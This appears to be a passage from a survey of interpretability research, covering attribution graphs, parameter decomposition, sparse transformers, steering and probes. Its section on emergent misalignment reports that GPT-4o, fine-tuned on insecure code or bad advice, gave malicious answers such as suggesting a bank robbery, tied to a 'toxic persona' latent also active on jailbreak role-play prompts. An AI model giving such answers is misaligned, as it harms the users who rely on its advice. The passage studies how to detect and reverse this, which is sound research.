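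Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each latent in a graph of Gemma 2 2B, sorts the descriptions into supernodes and revises the groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one. On 100 questions with an intermediate step, such as the one about Dallas, the method found a supernode for that step in 97. In two of the other three, it missed relevant latents, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none.

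They also compared the automatic method with how people had grouped the latents in 15 graphs. A language model was given a description of a supernode and had to pick its member from ten descriptions of latents. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of roughly similar size. In a second test, which used the texts that activate the latents, both kinds of group scored about 82%. The first test probably favours the automatic method because that method groups latents by their descriptions. A person may group latents with different descriptions because they have the same role, as with the word "digital".

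On arithmetic, the automatic groups were too coarse to recover the known pathways. The method ignores each latent's layer, position and connections to other latents, which together make up a pathway. It may be more useful for choosing graphs to study. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of text from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and found two of the ten interesting. In one, latents for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water.

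### From one prompt to a general pathway

An attribution graph describes what happened on one prompt, whereas a biochemist's map of how yeast breaks down sugar also applies to the next batch. *The Circuits Research Landscape* calls the graph an execution trace because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

Combining graphs is difficult because the latents change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no latent that promotes this word in all of them. The latents also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. Supernodes hide this splitting within one graph, but the "say during" supernode of another graph may contain different latents.

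A more direct approach is to ignore the prompts and use the fixed part of the connection between two latents, which runs straight through the residual stream. But millions of latents share that stream, so pairs that are never active together can still have large weights between them. The strongest connections of a latent for naming games included many unrelated ones. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by rescaling each weight V:

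V × (average of the product of the two strengths) / (average strength of the target)

With the correction, a pair of latents that are never active together scores zero, and more of the remaining connections make sense. But if one latent reliably silences another, the two will rarely be active together, so the correction removes some inhibitory connections, a kind the graphs already miss. It can also rank a tiny weight highly if the two latents it connects are often active together.

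The approach worked best for addition, where the researchers could restrict it to latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. They could then interpret most of the connections. For example, latents for numbers ending in 5 received input from the lookup latents for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. For most other behaviour, Ameisen and colleagues found the general connections hard to understand, partly because these connections leave out everything that attention heads carry between positions.

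## Can the units be found in the weights themselves?

Researchers learn latents from recorded activations, so the latents depend on the recorded text as well as on the network. Suppose one layer passes its input on unchanged. A transcoder for that layer can learn five latents if the inputs point in five directions and fifty if they point in fifty, although the layer does the same thing in both cases. Latents also belong to a second network, the transcoder, which has a different design from the original. A researcher can see which of the transcoder's weights produce a latent for Texas, but not which of the model's own weights perform the corresponding computation, whereas Beadle and Tatum could trace a missing chemical step to a gene.

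Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces, each meant to implement one mechanism. Researchers then work out what each piece does.

### Three conditions on the pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and looks for several lists of the same length that add up to it. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, one of these lists should contain the share of every weight that encodes this fact. Removing that list should change the network's answers about the sky without affecting unrelated answers.

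There are endless ways to split a list of numbers into a sum, so the method imposes three conditions.

1. Faithfulness. The components add up to the original weights.
2. Minimality. On any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. Simplicity. Each component uses as few layers as possible, and as few directions as possible within each layer.

The simplicity condition rules out treating the whole network as a single component, and minimality rules out making every individual weight its own component.

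For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output. It keeps the k most influential components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Researchers have to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses, and gradient estimates are often poor. The method also needs a lot of memory, because every component is as large as the network. For a small network with 28 million weights, 10,000 components would contain 280 billion numbers.

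Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these large components with much smaller ones. They write each weight matrix as

W ≈ U1V1ᵀ + U2V2ᵀ + U3V3ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, V, and writes that amount along another direction, U. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

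Small networks trained alongside the subcomponents predict the causal importance of each one, g(x), for each input x. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent on this input, and a value of 0 means that removing it should make no difference. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with 0.4 ends up somewhere between 0.4 and 1, and one with 0 can end up anywhere between 0 and 1. Training penalises any change these masks make to the output. A second penalty lowers the importances, so that the method marks as few subcomponents as possible as needed.

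Partial removal catches mistakes that complete removal would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a value and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them completely would suggest that neither is important. But when masks scale them by 0.9 and 0.2, they contribute 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, and the output changes.

### Recovering a known answer

The researchers first tried the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew, including the one that stores five features in two dimensions. Its matrix W has two rows and five columns, and each column is the arrow for one feature. They expected five subcomponents, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. When only feature 0 is active, the network multiplies the other four columns by zero as it compresses its input, so weakening them at that step changes nothing. Weakening them when the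 network expands the result is also harmless, because the values for the other features stay at or below zero and ReLU sets them to zero.

We could also split W into its two rows, which satisfies faithfulness with only two simple pieces. The arrow for feature 0 lies along the first row's axis and needs only that piece, but the other four arrows need both. If the features occur equally often and one at a time, an input needs 1.8 pieces on average, compared with one if we use the columns. The penalty on importance therefore favours the columns.

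The researchers allowed 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the columns of W, and the others had almost no effect. The directions of these five had a cosine of 1.000 with the true directions, and their lengths averaged 99.3% of the true lengths. The attribution-based method had recovered only about 90% of the lengths.

They then inserted a layer that passes the two-dimensional vector on unchanged, like the one in this section's first example. Its weights should form two subcomponents, because carrying a two-dimensional vector takes two and nearly every input needs both. A data-driven method might instead give each of the five features its own subcomponent, which reads and writes only along that feature's arrow. Those five add up to 2.5 times the layer's real weights, so an extra subcomponent has to subtract 1.5 times the weights. The table gives the output when only feature 0 is active,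 which should be 1.

| Pieces switched on | Output along feature 0 |
|---|---|
| Feature 0's piece alone | 1 |
| All six pieces | 1 |
| The five feature pieces | 2.5 |
| Feature 0's piece and the extra piece | −0.5 |

The five-way split looks perfect if we keep only the piece that seems to matter or all five pieces. The random masks also test other combinations, and the split fails for those. The stochastic method found two subcomponents for this layer and five for W, while the attribution-based method failed on this network.

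Other toy networks were less clear-cut. One computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and the researchers were not sure in advance how its output weights should divide. The attribution-based method had split them into about 100 pieces, one for each function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that always act together, which amounts to one large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier method gave the wrong answer because k was badly chosen. The stochastic method also produced about 100 pieces when they set the penalty on importance too high, just as an SAE's penalty affects which latents it learns. They later traced much of this splitting to a flaw in how they calculated the masks.

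### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

Lee Sharkey's group at Goodfire has since decomposed a complete language model, except for the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model with 67 million weights on ordinary text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 are in use. The model needs an average of 205 subcomponents at each token position, about 2% of those in use.

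The new method makes two main changes. The first addresses the problem that random masks seldom include the most damaging combinations. In the five-way split above, the errors cancel on average, since the extra piece subtracts as much as the unneeded feature pieces add. The new method therefore also uses an optimiser to search for the masks that damage the output most, and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. The second change is an extra penalty on subcomponents that the model needs often. Some subcomponents had combined two unrelated computations, one when the reading along V was positive and another when it was negative, like the two poles of a neuron. The penalty favours separating them.

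The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, with the rest masked at random | 2.84 | 27% |
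| Only the needed ones | 2.94 | 12% |

When the model uses only the needed subcomponents, the probability it typically gives to the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The 12% figure is close to the 10% that OpenAI reported when it replaced activations in one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstruction. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced nearly the whole network, which is harder, but their network was also tiny by comparison.

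They also compared subcomponents with transcoders, and found evidence that transcoders can learn something other than the original computation. They trained transcoders for all four MLPs together, so each one received activations containing the errors of those before it. The best of these raised the prediction loss by 0.32. When the researchers instead gave such transcoders the original model's clean activations, which should have made the task easier, they raised the loss by 1.6 to 2.2. The later transcoders had apparently learned to correct the earlier ones' mistakes. Subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions. They were therefore more consistent than the transcoders, though some transcoders were more accurate under the conditions they had trained for.

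### What the pieces do

Many of the subcomponents are easy to describe. In the attention weights of the second layer, one responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, another to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The researchers tested a larger set by asking a language model to find the odd one out among five passages, four of which used the same subcomponent. Subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents on this test once they ignored importances below 0.1.

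The method also gives a new account of attention. A head scores an earlier position by comparing a query from the current position with a key from the earlier one. Because the query and key weights are now sums of subcomponents, the score is a sum over pairs of them. Each term has the form

(VQ · x)(UQ · UK)(VK · y)

where x and y are the activations at the current and earlier positions. (The model also adjusts the middle factor for the distance between the two positions.) The subcomponents for "to be" and for "it" form one such pair, which detects phrases like "it is". The second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, so it has 720 pairs, and these stay the same for every prompt. The pairs of latents that Kamath and colleagues used change with each prompt.

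Most of these subcomponents span several of the layer's six heads. One pair makes the model attend to the most recent tokens. Its weights are largest in the head that most consistently attends to the previous token, but it also works through other heads. When the researchers removed its contribution from the attention scores, every head that had attended strongly or moderately to recent tokens stopped doing so. Someone describing the layer head by head would find the same job in several heads, mixed with other jobs. This may partly explain why researchers have struggled to give each head a single role.

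A bracket example comes closer to a complete pathway. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 54.7%. Two MLP subcomponents contribute most directly to this prediction. Removing one lowers the probability to 15.8%, removing the other to 24.3%, and removing both to 4.6%. The model then favours other closing marks, such as ")", so it still predicts that something will close but no longer identifies which mark to use.

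The test of composition is whether the joint effect follows from the separate ones. If the two effects add in log-odds, the natural scale for combining evidence about a yes-or-no outcome, removing both subcomponents should leave 4.8%. The measured value is close, at 4.6%. The match may be partly luck, because this is one prompt and one subcomponent acts partly through the same later pathway as the other.

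The full mechanism is larger than these two pieces suggest. Fourteen subcomponents were enough to predict ">" when the researchers switched everything else off, but the prediction failed completely when the optimiser could switch the others partly back on. The model also predicts ">" two tokens earlier, right after "u". A graph of that prediction had 162 subcomponents and withstood this harder test. Many neat circuits in the literature have passed only the easier kind of test, in which everything else is switched off.

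### Costs and failures

The optimiser can still break the decomposition if it searches for long enough. The researchers measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. It would be at most about 10.8 if the masked model gave each of the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents make the predictions far worse than guessing.

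Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise, and the noise normally cancels out. An optimiser can remove the idle circuits that push in one direction and keep those that push in the other, which turns harmless noise into a large error. The researchers do not yet know how much robustness is enough, so it is hard to tell whether a failure after 160 steps comes from this artificial noise or from a mechanism that the decomposition has missed.

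The evidence on uniqueness is mixed, because the method finds a fairly stable number of subcomponents but not a stable set of them. When the researchers allowed from half to four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every latent they were given. (The figure of 9,972 was counted differently.) That stability is a clear improvement on dictionaries whose latents keep splitting as the dictionary grows. But when the researchers repeated the decomposition from different random starting values, the best-matching write directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48, and the average for whole subcomponents was 0.28. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 on their write directions.

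The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions and no single correct one, which would make subcomponents unlike enzymes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents covered a stable subspace, and subcomponents that vary between runs might also cover one.

The method needs a lot of computation, which will matter for larger models. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of what the original model trained on, and each training step included several rounds of the search for damaging masks. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts the causal importances has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain.

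This network also raises a question about the first test. An SAE's encoder computes whether a latent is active with one weighted sum and a threshold. This network is a large transformer, and it computes whether a subcomponent is needed using the activations from every layer and the whole passage, including later text. The subcomponent itself is simple, but nobody has explained the rule for when the model needs it, and a short label such as "the word *it*" only approximates that rule.

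The subcomponents are also smaller than the mechanisms that Braun and colleagues first described. Each belongs to one matrix, so a fact stored across several layers would have to be a group of subcomponents. The researchers built a method for grouping them but rarely used it in their analyses. They also have not worked out how subcomponents combine when their outputs pass through the nonlinear part of an MLP. Their graphs show which subcomponents influenced which others, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output.

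### Rewriting an emoticon

Subcomponents do have one clear advantage over latents, which is that a researcher can edit them in the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They chose one and left its read direction, V, unchanged. They replaced its write direction, U, with the direction that makes the model predict the letter "o". In the edited matrix, the term UVᵀ becomes

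−α û Vᵀ

Here û is the direction for "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit needs the minus sign because this subcomponent's reading is negative when it detects an emoticon. The edited model tends to complete emoticons as the surprised face, ":o".

This is the closest counterpart so far to the mutant moulds. The researchers changed a place they had identified in the weights, and one specific behaviour changed as they had predicted. However, they chose this example because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and the edit also had some effect on other text.

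The researchers also compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small adjustment to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text near emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. So the hand edit isn't yet the best way to change a model's behaviour when examples are available. But it required no examples of the new behaviour, and the researchers knew what they were changing.

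### Networks with few connections

Parameter decomposition has to untangle a network's weights after training. Another approach is to train the network so that its weights are readable from the start. Anthropic did something similar in 2022 by changing an activation function to make neurons easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between neurons instead.

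They trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, starting with every weight in use and gradually reducing the share they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections that the network needs elsewhere.

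The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that still performed well when everything else was fixed at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between its parts. At the same level of general performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models, where almost every weight is nonzero. Some of this difference comes from counting edges, because any two parts that can be connected in a dense model are connected, so even a circuit with few parts has many edges.

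The circuit for closing a quotation is small enough to describe in full. A Python string can begin with a single or a double quotation mark and must end with the same kind.

1. The first MLP converts the opening mark into two values. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first value as its key. The final token supplies a constant query, so the head attends to the opening mark.
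3. The head copies the second value to the current position. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

The quotation circuit has 12 parts and nine edges. A part is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where one of these reads from or writes to the residual stream. When the researchers removed only the parts of such circuits, performance on the tasks fell sharply. The quotation circuit's main components have only 41 connections, including those nine, so a researcher might have been able to find the circuit without starting from the task. Only some of its parts have the same meaning throughout the training text.

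### Fooling the bracket counter

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". One attention head detects open brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and if the average is higher, the model outputs "]]".

An average is a poor way to count, and the researchers used this to predict the model's mistakes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts "]]". If the same list is 20 tokens long, the average falls to 0.1 and the model wrongly predicts "]". An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can cause the opposite error by pushing the average for a simple list above the threshold.

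The real model made both kinds of mistake, even with the whole network running. This strongly supports the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict new failures instead of describing text they had already seen. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way.

This circuit is harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think the circuit would be difficult to trace without knowing the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day examining each by hand. In harder tasks, a concept often remains spread over several parts of the network that also do other work.

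### Can a single weight have a job?

If circuits in sparse models are readable, individual weights might be readable too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this without choosing a task in advance. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to pick out those places, for example by looking for verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

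The researchers scored each program by restoring the weight only at the positions the program picked out, and then only at all the other positions. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the prediction loss by 10 units. If restoring it at the chosen positions lowers the loss by eight units, the program recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it at the other positions lowers the loss by only one unit, or 10% of the effect, the program has missed little. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so this program scores 80%. A weight needs at least 75% to pass. The program may pick out no more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions like "everywhere".

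They tested a sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, two models trained on simple stories (one sparse, one dense), and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the program | New text | Reliably on new text |
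|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The drop from left to right shows the risk of testing a description only on the examples that inspired it. Pythia-70m looks more than half as interpretable as the sparse story model on the original text, but its score falls almost to zero under the strictest test.

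The sparse models do better among their most important weights, roughly a quarter of which pass the strictest test, but most of their nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. The programs also specify only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so a weight that passes has met only part of the first test. For dense models, the results are a good reason to look for larger pieces, as parameter decomposition does, instead of interpreting weights one by one.

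### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models are easier to interpret than dense ones but less capable. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes its predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, because there are more possible places to put those weights, but it also takes more computing power to run. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. They have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

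The sparse models are therefore useful mainly if we can use them to learn about dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" between them. A bridge before every attention layer and every MLP translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation, as well as good predictions when one model does the first part of the computation and the other finishes it.

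The researchers then gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the value that records the type of mark from double to single. They used the bridge to translate this change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon worked less well.

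This is some evidence that the dense model also represents the type of mark at that point, and weaker evidence that it uses the same circuit. The researchers trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so the two agree partly by design. A bridge also works much like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it can introduce errors. The failure on long nested lists is more persuasive on this point because nobody had trained those models to agree.

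Sparse and dense models also tend to have high or low loss on the same tokens. We would expect this of any two competent models, since some tokens are easier to predict, so it is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. A better test would be to check a detailed prediction from a sparse circuit, such as the length at which the model starts to fail on nested lists, in separately trained dense models.

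Gao and colleagues propose two ways forward. One is to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in larger dense models. The other is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, which would need far less computing power. A narrow model could help people investigate a specific worry, but it would have the same weakness as the early circuits found for one task at a time, because a part that has one clear job in text about refusals may have several others in other text.

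## Does changing one unit change behaviour as predicted?

A biochemist can predict roughly how much a dose of fomepizole will slow its target enzyme. The test of separate change is whether an experimenter can similarly predict the effect of changing one unit in a language model.

When changing a unit changes behaviour as predicted, the result can support the claim that people can use the unit to control the model, or the claim that the unit is part of the mechanism that normally produces the behaviour. The first claim can be true without the second. Similarly, injecting insulin under the skin lowers blood sugar, although the body's own insulin comes from the pancreas.

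### Steering and its dose

Researchers usually test a direction by steering. At a chosen layer, they add the same vector to the residual stream at every token:

x' = x + αd

Here d is the direction and α is the dose. The direction can come from a latent's decoder or from labelled text, as the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't (a difference of means). Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, which holds a latent at a fixed strength c on every token. They left the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so clamping is equivalent to adding (c − f)d, where f is the latent's normal strength at that token.

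To see why the dose matters, suppose the added vector has no effect on later layers and raises the model's score for one word, "hair", by α. The model converts scores into probabilities exponentially, so this multiplies the odds of "hair" by e^α. If the word starts with a probability of 0.1% at every position, we get the following.

| Dose (α) | Probability of "hair" at each position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
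| 3 | 2% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 9 | 89% |

A dose of 3 produces about two mentions in 100 words, which could pass for ordinary writing. A dose of 6 ruins the text. In a real model, later layers respond to the added vector, so the curve will differ, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows the same pattern with a "hair" latent in Gemma 2. With a low dose, the model continued "She saw" with a sentence about a woman in black clothes, as if nothing had changed. With a well-chosen dose, it described a girl with messy hair, and with a high dose, it only repeated "hair".

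In the most famous demonstration, in May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the replies began to focus on the bridge, and UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) describes a model that brought the bridge into every output. Turning up this latent clearly changed the model's behaviour, and the effect matched the label that researchers had chosen by reading texts.

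The demonstration is weaker evidence about the latent's normal function. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the latent is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Anthropic steered with activations far above the latent's normal range, so we learn little about the effect of its much more common weak activations.

### Steering against asking

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how well steering works in general, which striking examples don't show. They tested two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, at two layers in each. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents. The model then had to follow ordinary instructions while working one of these concepts into its answer.

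Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3/(1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall, so just repeating "hair" doesn't earn a high score. The researchers tried 14 doses for each concept, chose the best one using half of the instructions, and reported results on the other half.

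The table shows averages over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one that doesn't, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
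| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most about one answer in six was acceptable on all three ratings. Prompting has an unfair advantage in this comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference of means doesn't have this advantage, since it also just adds a vector, although it needs labelled examples.

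The last two rows are the most informative for our question. When Wu and colleagues chose latents by how well they detected the concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse. A latent can therefore detect a concept well without being good for steering the model towards it.

With every steering method, a larger dose also made the model worse at following the instruction. Wu and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work, including Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested whether steering latents could reduce social biases. This side effect makes it harder to pass the test of separate change, since a dose large enough to introduce the concept may also disrupt unrelated abilities.

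### Choosing latents by their effects

Arad and colleagues thought the latents used for steering in AxBench were often the wrong ones. They distinguish input features, which track what is in the text, from output features, which influence what the model writes. To find output features, they multiply a latent's decoder vector by the model's final weights to list the tokens the latent should promote. They then turn the latent up on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. This takes one run of the model per latent.

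Few latents scored highly as both input and output features. Input features were most common in the first half of the network, and output features were most common in the last third. The table compares steering scores on the larger Gemma model before and after Arad and colleagues removed latents with little effect on the output.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
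| SAE latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with a clear effect on the output | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as nearly a threefold improvement on the original results, but part of the gain appeared before they selected any latents. At layer 31, repeating the experiment raised the score by 0.247, and selection added only 0.083. They suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain the first increase. The selected average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while LoRA and prompting were scored on all concepts. The result shows that a quick test can identify latents that steer the model better, but not that SAEs provide a usable latent for most concepts.

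Better labels help too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the topic tags that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a separate dose for each. On several of the sites' topics, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained behind prompting. Removing Arad and colleagues' output test made only a modest difference. These results suggest that poor automatic labels caused much of the original failure, although again the figures cover only the best matches. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking labels than for running a product.

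Some latents barely respond even after researchers have screened them for an effect. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), every latent in the main comparison had already shown at least a small effect on the output, yet between 2.7% and 46% of them, depending on the model and layer, did not reach the required response at any dose tested. Both extremes come from the same 9-billion-weight model, at layers 20 and 36.

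Choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour isn't the best approach either, according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026). Latents that point in a similar direction to a trained probe, including some that may have split from a common feature, often steer about as well. This helps anyone who only wants to steer the model, but it makes it harder to argue that any one of these latents is the unit responsible for the behaviour.

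### A latent for morally questionable characters

OpenAI researchers used latents to investigate emergent misalignment, whose cause they did not know. Jan Betley and colleagues had coined the term after finding that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training on bad advice has the same effect. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

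Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the cause as follows.

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.
2. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased the most.
3. They added each of these directions to the original GPT-4o and measured how often it gave misaligned answers. For the promising ones, they adjusted the dose so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten with the strongest effects.
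4. Only then did they interpret the ten by looking at the texts that activated them.

The strongest latent, number 10 in the ranking, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a fictional villain. It also responded to prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a role to play. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents were related to sarcasm.

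OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that turning latent 10 up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. This removed almost all the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. So the latent is probably part of the cause, but some models had other ways of producing bad answers.

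This latent's effects were specific in some respects. Turning it up made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while turning up a latent for satire did. None of the ten latents reproduced any misaligned model's full mix of bad behaviour. The steering strengths needed to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short, and OpenAI compares steering to a "blunt instrument".

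The latent's activity also gave an early warning of misalignment, increasing when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Models became misaligned when the proportion of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This supports the idea that the latent tracks a stage in the process, which steering alone wouldn't have shown. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of correct code, a simple alternative to steering, removed nearly all of its misalignment.

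OpenAI later looked for latents whose activity had *fallen* during the harmful training. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that the latent whose activity fell most responds to instructional writing and to the marker that opens each of the assistant's answers. Increasing its activity reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other latents that could realign a model made it less coherent.

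Turning up many of the latents in this second search made a misaligned model behave well, but turning them down in the original model had little effect. OpenAI suggests that these latents protect against misalignment, whereas the persona latents drive it. An experimenter who had only turned them up might have concluded that losing one was enough to cause misalignment.

### Reading a concept with and without latents

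Units that help us read what a model represents would also be useful, for instance to detect harmful requests. The usual tool is a linear probe, which calculates w · x + b from the activations x. An SAE probe uses the strengths of a few latents in place of x. If the network represents the concept with one of those latents, the SAE probe has far fewer numbers to learn, so it should need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up coincidences.

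*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, tested for this advantage in settings where it should be greatest, such as when examples are scarce or labels contain mistakes. SAE probes won on some datasets but did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression in every setting. Adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently help either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising early results repeatedly misled the team, then disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare with.

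Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on different kinds of prompts from those used in training. SAEs again did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. This was one reason the team turned away from fundamental SAE research.

These comparisons are good evidence against using today's SAEs as detectors when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence about whether latents are real units. A probe on the full activations can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it can combine many clues that have separate causes. Similarly, a doctor may diagnose liver disease better from a full set of blood tests than from the level of one enzyme, even though the enzyme is a real part of the liver. A linear probe's success doesn't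 show that the direction it finds is a unit either, because the model may never use that direction.

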